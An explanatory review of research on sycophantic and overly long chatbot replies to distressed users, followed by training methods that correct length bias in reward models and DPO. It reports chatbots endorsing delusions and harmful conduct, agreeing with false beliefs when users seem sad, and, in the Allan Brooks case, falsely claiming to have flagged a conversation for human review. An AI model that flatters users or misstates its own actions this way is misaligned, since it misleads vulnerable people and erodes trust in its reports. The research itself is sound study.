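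Some students gave good reasons for liking structured, thorough answers. One said that bullet points made the advice easier to absorb because the reader didn't have to search for it. Another took a thorough explanation as a sign that the writer cared and wanted to help. Skjuve and colleagues suggest that this reaction may be common, since a detailed answer looks as if someone spent time on it. A human writer usually did, but a language model can produce the same detail in seconds, so readers who judge care by length may trust it too much.

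The comparison was also a little unfair to the professionals, because Norwegian rules restrict the individual health advice they can give online. GPT-4 had no such restriction, which may partly explain why students found its advice more concrete.

### A single answer and a conversation

These results conflict less than they seem to with those from simulated conversations, because the tasks differ. Someone who writes to ung.no or the therapists' forum typically gets one answer and may not come back, so a fairly full answer makes sense and a question in return would be of little use. In a conversation, a chat model can find out what the person needs before it advises, and it can add anything it left out in a later reply.

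The readers were also judging answers to other people's problems, in a classroom or an online survey. Skjuve and colleagues left out questions about suicide, eating disorders and sexual abuse to protect the students. A student who finds a list of eight coping techniques useful at school might not get through it during a panic attack, but the study can't show whether that is true.

In both studies, readers also judged two answers to each question, which makes omissions easier to notice, as with preference pairs. Neither study varied length while keeping the content fixed, and Skjuve and colleagues don't report how long the answers were. The students may have preferred GPT-4's answers for their practical advice, and would perhaps have liked shorter versions even more.

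Still, human raters in both studies compared the models' answers with those of professionals and mostly favoured the models'. This is strong evidence against the idea that people with ordinary worries find such answers overwhelming. For acute distress, the evidence comes from either calm human readers or simulated distressed ones, and neither is a good substitute for a person in that state.

### What users say

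Researchers have collected mostly positive accounts from people who turn to chat models with their own problems. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues surveyed 270 adults in 29 countries who had repeatedly used ChatGPT for emotional support, collecting the main data in April 2024. About 27% of the participants had a diagnosed mental health disorder. Of all participants, 37% rated ChatGPT very helpful for this purpose, 36% helpful and 26% a little helpful, and only one person said it was no help at all.

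Many respondents liked the quick, informative replies. Others valued being able to talk without burdening anyone. One woman used a chat model to vent when she was depressed or suicidal and didn't want to worry the people around her. A man whose father had died said the replies felt as if they came from someone who cared, which led him to open up more. Some said their mood, confidence or relationships had improved, though the survey relied on their own judgement of what had changed and why.

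The users' complaints sound more like the therapists'. Some users found the replies excessive or repetitive, and many found them too generic. One woman said a very general reply left her unmotivated to change anything. Luo and colleagues group these complaints together, so it is hard to tell how many people minded the length itself. Users might have minded a long reply less if it had dealt with their situation.

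Short replies could also hurt. One man said ChatGPT had only told him to see a doctor. A woman described a cold, official answer that urged her to get medical help but did little for her. Another found a distant reply invalidating. Luo and colleagues suspect that some of these replies came from safety rules about sensitive subjects such as suicide, and that users took them as coldness. Advice to get help may well be right, but a reply that contains little else can feel dismissive.

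Some users asked for ways to calm down or places to get treatment for depression, and a list is a sensible answer to that. Others wanted to be heard, and a list would not make them feel heard. A model often can't infer from one message which kind of help a person wants.

These accounts are heavily biased towards satisfied users. The researchers wanted to study regular use, so they excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for emotional support only once or twice. That ruled out people who wrote to it when distressed, got a page of generic advice and never tried again.

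## What sycophancy does to distressed and vulnerable users

People rarely know when a chat model has wrongly reassured them, so their satisfaction with a reply is weak evidence that it helped them. Experiments on calm volunteers provide better evidence about cause and effect. The main evidence of severe harm is the chat logs of people who developed delusions.

### Experiments on personal conflicts

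*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do.

| Messages | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
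| Statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible acts | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

The 87% is the human rate plus a gap of 48, which the paper appears to give in percentage points. For advice and harmful acts, the rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such a reply to about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in other ways.

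They then ran three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States to see how such approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from Reddit in which readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's conduct. In the third, participants recalled one of their own real conflicts, such as leaving someone out, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had told GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified in some conversations, and as unreasonable and unjustified in others.

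The table shows the difference between approval and disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
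| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Participants also trusted the approving replies more and rated them as better. When they wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflict, about 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Neither a friendly tone nor being told that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

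These effects may have occurred partly because the approving replies largely ignored the other person. According to the study's preprint, fewer than 10% of the approving model's messages in the live conversations suggested considering the other person's point of view.

This is strong evidence that people's judgement shifts with the verdict they receive, but weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the alternative was a model told to disapprove. Some of the gap may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than approval making them more certain. The experiments had no neutral condition, and the researchers report that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so the disapproving model probably misled some participants who were in the right.

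The researchers chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone, and they measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not their later behaviour. The effects held across differences in personality, background and attitudes to AI, so sycophancy can probably sway people who aren't especially vulnerable. The experiments don't show whether it sways vulnerable people more.

### Warm models and sad users

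A user's distress can also change the answer a model gives. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

The original and warm versions then answered 1,625 questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models answered 4% to 35% of them incorrectly, depending on the model and the subject. The researchers also asked the questions again with an added sentence that expressed a feeling, a wrong belief or both.

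| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several analyses, so the smaller differences between rows mean little. Anger and happiness did not significantly widen the gap. In the paper's example, a user feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

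Extra training doesn't explain the result. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the cold models' error rates ranged from three percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had an effect similar to warm training, but smaller and less consistent. The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so developers who rely on those tests could miss the problem.

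No users took part in this study, and adding a sad sentence to a trivia question imitates distress only crudely. But distress expressed in a message can make a model, at least one trained to be warm, more likely to give a wrong answer that agrees with the user. This result complicates the expectation that excess length mainly harms distressed users and sycophancy mainly harms vulnerable ones.

### Chat logs from people with delusions

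A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite evidence against it. Under clinical guidelines, therapists should not go along with delusions, but an agreeable chat model may do so. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested general models and commercial therapy chatbots with messages from invented clients. One client was sure of being dead and wondered why everyone was acting so normally. Several therapy chatbots failed to say that the client was alive, and one offered sympathy for difficult feelings "after passing away". Overall, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

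A team with several of the same members later studied real conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained logs containing 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

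After reading samples of the logs, the researchers defined 28 codes for the behaviour of users and chatbots. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to apply the codes to every message. As a check, three people labelled each of 560 messages, and the majority label matched Gemini's 78% of the time. The table shows five of the codes for chatbot messages. The last column shows how many of the checked messages Gemini had flagged and how many of those the human majority confirmed.

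| What the chatbot's message does | Share of messages, averaged over users | Confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

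The figures for affirmation and claims of consciousness look fairly sound, but the true rate for grand significance could be much lower. Moore and colleagues give the share of chatbot messages with any sign of sycophancy as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures count summaries of what the user said as a sign of sycophancy, although good listeners also give them.

The researchers had no logs from ordinary users for comparison. GPT-4o may have affirmed people just as often when they were planning a holiday or editing an essay. But in these logs, it kept affirming people whose beliefs had become dangerous. One user presented articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had uncovered something others had tried to suppress.

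Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help within its next few messages in about 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. People who checked Gemini's labels confirmed only three of ten messages it had flagged as enabling self-harm, so the 10% may be too high. Only three users sent five or more of the 69 messages, so the percentages are weak evidence about chatbots in general. But even a low rate of replies that encourage or enable self-harm is serious, and one of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

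For the 82 messages about violence towards others, one part of the paper says the chatbot encouraged the user in 17% of cases, and another part says 33%. Here too, the check confirmed only three of ten flagged messages.

### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyse his complete ChatGPT transcripts from a delusional episode in May 2025. The transcripts cover nearly a month and contain more than a million words. OpenAI had begun withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update in late April, so that update can't fully explain the episode.

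Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), ChatGPT convinced him that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, which it urged him to report to the US National Security Agency. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

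Beliefs like these can support one another. Someone who thinks he has found a way to break internet security has a good reason to warn the government. If the chat model urges him to do so, he has another reason to think the discovery is real.

The end of the episode shows how an agreeable model can build up a false story turn by turn. When Brooks realised what had happened, he wrote that someone needed to report it to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation inside the company for review. When Brooks questioned this, ChatGPT said it was true and added that his distress had automatically triggered a critical internal flag and that it had triggered another one manually. A few hours later, Brooks asked about the status of his report, and ChatGPT told him that the session had produced multiple critical flags and was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident.

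None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't request a human review and can't see whether automatic flags exist.

When Brooks expressed doubt, ChatGPT should have corrected its claim, but it gave him a more detailed version instead. ChatGPT also switched from endorsing his discovery to endorsing his complaint about it, so he was still getting the answer he hoped for.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

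Brooks eventually suspected that ChatGPT was being sycophantic, but his delusion continued. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and his delusion also continued. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test whether good reasoning would be enough to protect users from such delusions.

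In their model, a user wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot responds with one piece of evidence, such as a news headline. The user then updates their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Vaccines are safe in this simulated world, and each headline suggests so with probability 3/5. If they were dangerous, the probability would be 2/5. A headline that suggests danger therefore multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by

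$$\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$$

and a reassuring headline divides the odds by 1.5. A user who starts undecided is 60% sure of danger after one alarming headline, 69% sure after two and 77% sure after three. It takes 12 more alarming headlines than reassuring ones to make the user 99% sure.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the day's two headlines at random, while a sycophantic one gives whatever answer best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing a headline if necessary. The user's chance of stating an opinion equals their confidence in it, so someone who is 60% sure there is danger says so 60% of the time. Each agreeable reply therefore makes the user more likely to repeat the opinion and receive more support for it.

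Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a falsehood at some point, while almost none did with an impartial chatbot. Even when only 10% of its replies were sycophantic, the chatbot misled significantly more users than the impartial one did. A chatbot that invented headlines at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users than a sycophantic one.

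Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helped, but didn't solve the problem. A short calculation shows why. An impartial chatbot reports an alarming headline 40% of the time. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot reports an alarming headline whenever either of the two is alarming, which has probability

$$1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

The user's fear then tends to grow, although every headline is real.

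The researchers also simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. These users did much better. Sycophancy still misled significantly more of them when it appeared in 10% to 50% of replies, but above 50% they could easily detect it. A chatbot that selected true headlines was harder to detect than one that made headlines up, and it misled these users more often.

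The result for informed users is more convincing, because the first group wrongly assumed that the chatbot was impartial. Both groups also depended on the chatbot for all their evidence, whereas a real person can ask a doctor or a friend. Both also started out undecided, whereas most people would initially doubt a claim such as having invented faster-than-light travel. Chandra and colleagues report that a better starting belief lowers the rate of delusion without changing the overall pattern.

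The paper also describes the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems doubtful, because a stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would not be misled by it at all. The simulations show that careful reasoning may not protect someone who relies on an agreeable source, but they can't measure how often real people are misled.

### When a sycophantic reply is also long

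A long sycophantic reply can do more than tell users that they are right, as a short one does. It can also develop their idea, give reasons for it and suggest what to discuss next. Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern of this kind in the logs, in which the chatbot rephrased and extended something the user had said, then told the user that they were unique and that the idea had grand implications. When one user mentioned a thought about stillness and machine sentience, the chatbot called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy" and asked whether to explore it further.

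The Bayesian model suggests how longer replies could make this worse. It allows only one piece of evidence per reply. If each reply gave four supporting points and the user treated them as independent, three replies could take an undecided user past 99% confidence. The points wouldn't actually be independent, because the chatbot would have produced all of them to support the same opinion, but a user may mistake them for separate reasons when they appear as separate bullet points.

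A long reply can also make a bad decision easier to carry out. The one to the woman whose mother has dementia offers to help with both the resignation and the move, which removes some of the steps at which she might have reconsidered.

On the other hand, a long reply has more room for a caveat or a counterargument, and an exhausted reader may not finish it. Short replies can also be sycophantic. For the Reddit posts described above, the models had to give a verdict with no explanation, and they still sided with the poster about half the time.

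Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of length and sycophancy. Their warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, averaging 734 characters against 877, yet made more mistakes. Longer replies had slightly lower error rates, and adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth on errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points, so length explains little of the warm models' lower accuracy. The analysis measured how often the models were wrong, not whether a long false answer convinces more people than a short one.

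None of these studies varied length and agreement separately and then measured what users believed. The conflict experiments varied approval, tone and the supposed author, but not length. The 28 codes for the chat logs don't include reply length. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as many messages after a message that expressed romantic interest, and for over 50% more after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. These are correlations, and they don't measure how long each message was.

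### Objections to the case reports

The evidence of severe harm comes from people who came forward because something had gone wrong. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so their study can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered a much larger sample of 185 accounts, about half of them from relatives, partners and others who knew the user. The researchers identified delusions in 102 cases, most commonly a belief that the AI was conscious. These accounts, too, came from people who came forward because something had gone wrong.

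The number of reports is hard to interpret without a base rate. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, according to Chandra and colleagues, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in 10,000 of those users developed a delusion within a year for unrelated reasons, a rate invented here for illustration, 50,000 people with delusions would also happen to have used ChatGPT. A few hundred reports could therefore be coincidence, or they could be a small fraction of the real harm, since most people who are affected probably never contact a support group or a researcher.

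The direction of causation is also uncertain. Someone entering a manic or psychotic episode may write to a chatbot all night because they are ill, and their messages may draw delusional replies from it. Some users in the logs reported earlier psychiatric diagnoses, though Torres had no such history.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used the same logs to test whether the influence ran only from user to chatbot. Its statistical model fitted the data much better when it also allowed delusional messages from the chatbot to make later ones from the user more likely (likelihood-ratio statistic 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). This is evidence that the chatbots did more than reflect what users already believed, but it doesn't show that these users would have stayed well with a less agreeable chatbot. The result also relies on the same imperfect labels.

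Another objection is that most of the logs come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *DelusionEval* (August 2026) tested newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories taken from 18 users' transcripts and reported that they still behaved in ways associated with delusional spirals. This is good evidence that the behaviour has persisted across several generations of models, but the test doesn't measure harm to users.

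Chatbots also help some people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more than people on a waiting list. That result may not apply to general chat models, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. But the trial and the satisfied users whom Luo and colleagues surveyed make it unlikely that emotional conversations with chatbots are harmful in general.

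Some behaviour that looks sycophantic in the logs may help distressed users. Moore and colleagues note that patients can benefit from talking about suicidal thoughts and from having someone acknowledge the feelings behind them. A model trained to withhold all validation would therefore also fail these users, by denying them that acknowledgement.

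## Remedies in training and in products

The simplest way to stop training from lengthening replies is to penalize length. Developers subtract a small amount from the reward for every token, so an extra paragraph increases the total reward only if it raises the reward model's score by more than the penalty for its tokens.

### Subtracting a penalty for length

If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $|y|$ is the length of the answer, the corrected reward is

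$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

The covariance theorem suggests how large $\alpha$ should be. Under weak optimisation, average length changes by roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(|y|, r')$, and

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(|y|,\; r - \alpha|y|\big) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(|y|, r\big) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}\big(|y|\big)$$

Replies neither grow nor shrink when the length penalty is $\alpha = \mathrm{Cov}(|y|, r)/\mathrm{Var}(|y|)$, the slope of the best-fitting line through a plot of score against length. They still grow under a smaller penalty and shrink under a larger one. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this slope changes as the model's answers change. A penalty that was right at the start of training may therefore be wrong later.

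Early attempts to shorten replies through training went badly. Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty scaled to the spread of the rewards. On RLCD, it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with one trained by ordinary PPO. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward failed to rise during training. Rescaling the rewards to a steady average and spread worked better on WebGPT, where answers fell from 230 tokens to 128 with a win rate of 49%. It reduced quality more on the other two datasets.

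Later results are more encouraging. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, used a reward model to pick preference pairs for DPO, subtracting a thousandth of a point per character from its scores. They also tried their own method, which instead subtracts the estimated average score for answers of similar length. The table gives results with one of their two reward models.

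| | Before DPO | DPO, original scores | DPO, fixed penalty | DPO, average for that length subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: mean reply (characters) | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B: length-controlled win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B: mean reply (characters) | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B: length-controlled win rate | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |

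The fixed penalty did nearly as well as the more elaborate method here, but it does not work reliably across reward models. Reward models score on different scales, so a penalty of a thousandth of a point may be large for one and negligible for another. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank chat models, the same penalty barely changed one reward model's ranking and made another's worse.

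Huang and colleagues' method also works for layout. Subtracting the average score for answers with a similar number of headings, list items and bold phrases raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 3.1 when the method corrected for length. But the method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If longer answers contain more useful information, it scores them too low. A setting can weaken the correction, but someone still has to decide how much of the preference for length is justified.

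### Separate scores for length and quality

ODIN builds the correction into the reward model. The model gives each answer two scores, $Q$ for quality and $L$ for length, and training makes their sum predict the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(Q_A + L_A - Q_B - L_B\big)$$

Training also reduces the quantity

$$\big|\rho(Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(L, |y|)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This pushes the correlation between $Q$ and length towards zero and the correlation between $L$ and length towards one. A further term discourages the two scores from relying on the same internal features. Developers then discard $L$ and train the chat model on $Q$ alone.

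In the original experiments, the correlation between $Q$ and length was −0.03, while accuracy on unseen pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chat models trained on $Q$ beat those trained with a length penalty when their replies were about equally long. Eight students who compared some of the answers also preferred ODIN's, although they had been told to consider brevity.

The near-zero correlation is less impressive than it looks. $Q$ agreed with raters on 82.4% of the pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but on only 45.4% of those where they had chosen the shorter one. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so $Q$ must have favoured it in about

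$$0.66 \times 0.824 + 0.34 \times 0.546 \approx 73\%$$

of them, more often than the raters did. The likely reason is that the correlation pools answers to different prompts. A score can be unrelated to length across thousands of answers and still favour the longer of two answers to the same question.

Another weakness of both ODIN and a fixed penalty is that they assume a straight-line relationship between length and score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that their reward model's scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. A per-token penalty that suits the first 100 tokens is therefore too heavy at 400. They trained a small network to predict the score from length alone, then trained the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with those predictions.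 They compared this method with the other two by using each reward model to label pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward model | Mean reply (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate | Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy when they chose the shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 | 58.6% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 227 | 57.7% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 244 | 58.9% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
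| Fitted curve | 174 | 62.2% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The penalty and ODIN made little difference in this test. The fitted curve shortened replies by almost a third and improved the win rate, and results with Gemma 2 9B were in the same direction. The reward model became less accurate on pairs where length had been a useful clue, because it no longer relied on length.

### Why DPO lengthens answers, and a correction

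DPO has no separate reward model to correct. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a small model on the HH-RLHF dataset, where preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as either.

A difference of four tokens in the data hardly seems enough to cause that, so Park and colleagues examined DPO's implicit reward, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. On the answers in the training data, the reward had little or no relation to length. On answers the trained model wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. DPO trains only on a fixed set of pairs, which doesn't include these new, longer answers, so nothing in the data corrects the reward's link to length.

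The form of the implied reward may also contribute. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \log\frac{\pi(t_j \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})}{\pi_0(t_j \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})}$$

If training makes the typical wording of preferred answers slightly more probable, every extra token in that style adds a little to the total.

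Park and colleagues' correction starts from the RLHF objective with the penalised reward $r - \alpha|y|$. Its best policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{\beta(r - \alpha|y|)}$. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} + \alpha|y| + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$$

and putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula for a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$ gives

$$P(w \text{ preferred to } l) = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)} + \alpha\big(|w| - |l|\big)\right)$$

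The only change from ordinary DPO is the last term. If the preferred answer is longer, that term accounts for part of the rater's choice, so the model learns less from the pair. If the preferred answer is shorter, the term is negative and the model learns more.

With this correction, replies stayed much closer to their original length. At the same strength of optimisation, win rates barely changed, even though the judge was a version of GPT-4 known to rate longer replies higher. Developers can also keep ordinary DPO's replies short by optimising more weakly, but the correction raised win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries compared with that approach. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled reply length and reached its peak win rate in the first tenth of its first pass through the data, whereas the corrected model kept improving for two passes.

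Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had less success with the correction when they applied it to four models in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. It shortened replies by 10% and 13% in the two models that their developers had already instruction-tuned. In the two that started as base models, replies were 13% and 7% longer than with ordinary DPO. Win rates rose for all four models, though for one by only a tenth of a point.

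### Training on requested lengths

Cai and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models' scores rose strongly with answer length, yet the models did no better than chance at identifying which of two answers obeyed a word limit. The scores also seemed to depend little on the question. When the researchers replaced each prompt with an unrelated one, the models still scored the same answer higher in at least 85% of pairs.

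Their remedy is to compare two prompts for one answer. Suppose that raters preferred a 150-word answer $w$ to an 80-word answer $l$. The researchers write one version of the prompt, $x_1$, with a limit that $w$ breaks, such as 100 words, and another, $x_2$, with a limit that $l$ meets. They train the reward model to give high values to both

$$\sigma\big(r(x, w) - r(x_1, w)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma\big(r(x_2, l) - r(x, l)\big)$$

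The answer is identical on both sides of each comparison, so its length can't explain the difference in score. The model has to learn whether the length fits the request. Training needs both kinds of comparison, because a model trained only on the first learns to mark down any prompt with a word limit, even if the answer obeys it.

The researchers added these comparisons to the ordinary preference data and used the resulting reward model to train a small chat model with PPO. Its replies were 54% shorter than those of a model trained with an ordinary reward model, and 49% of them were judged better than the starting model's, up from 40%. With ODIN, replies were 44% shorter and 45% were judged better. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, also repair the preference data, but by rewriting answers so that only length or only content changes.

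This is a good remedy for someone who knows how much they want to read. The woman whose mother has dementia didn't ask for a particular length, so the chat model would still have to infer how long its reply should be.

### Letting the right length depend on the question

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep ODIN's two scores but don't throw the length score away. A third output looks only at the prompt and decides how much length should count:

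$$r(x,y) = Q(x,y) + w(x)\,L(x,y)$$

If $w(x)$ is near zero, a longer answer gets no extra reward. Researchers trained chat models on WebGPT data and had GPT-4o compare the models' answers with those of a baseline trained on an ordinary reward model. The baseline's answers averaged 261 tokens.

| | Mean answer (tokens) | All questions: won / lost | Questions where length mattered: won / lost | Other questions: won / lost |
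|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 198 | 16% / 50% | 12% / 52% | 20% / 48% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% / 31% | 26% / 40% | 30% / 22% |
| Length weighted by question | 228 | 37% / 28% | 40% / 30% | 34% / 26% |

ODIN did well on questions where length was unimportant but badly where it mattered. The question-dependent version did well on both, with answers somewhat longer than ODIN's. However, the researchers sorted the questions by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, and a single rater's choice is weak evidence of how much detail a question needs. The weight $w(x)$ also comes from raters' choices, so if raters reward long answers to sad messages, the model will learn to favor them.

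More recent methods judge length against other answers to the same prompt. The clearest version is for tasks with a checkable answer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives a formula from Arora and Zanette in which a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y| - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to that prompt. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.87. The model therefore isn't penalised for the extra length a hard question needs, and a short wrong answer never earns more than a long correct one.

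Open-ended replies have no answer key, so *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a quality score instead. The model generates 16 answers to each prompt, and training adjusts the rewards in favour of the shorter ones. The shortest answers can also earn a bonus if their quality is among the best. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy, but the method was meant to cut redundant reasoning, so users may not see all of the reduction. In Li, Lou and colleagues' *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer on a chat test from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Their method kept it at 1,178 while the test score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Under this method, answers first grew, then shrank once quality had stopped improving.

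These results are the most impressive of any method here, because quality improved with almost no extra length. But a model learns only from the answers it produces. If all 16 replies to the woman whose mother has dementia are long lists, the shortest list gets the bonus. Even if one reply were two sentences long, it would still need a high quality score, and the LLM judges in Qi's study gave very low marks to counsellors' shortest replies.

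### Biases that persist in strong reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They gave each model a choice between a wrong answer and a correct answer to school mathematics problems. The correct answers averaged 171 words normally and 477 when padded. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer equally often in both forms.

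Length affected the judgements of all five models. An older model favoured the padded version of an answer, but several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards long answers, penalised verbosity. Some preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. The result comes from mathematics, where correctness is easy to check, so the bias may differ in conversation.

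The researchers could mostly fix this without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from the activations $h$ for each new answer:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

When the reward models chose among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general instructions. On mathematics, it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

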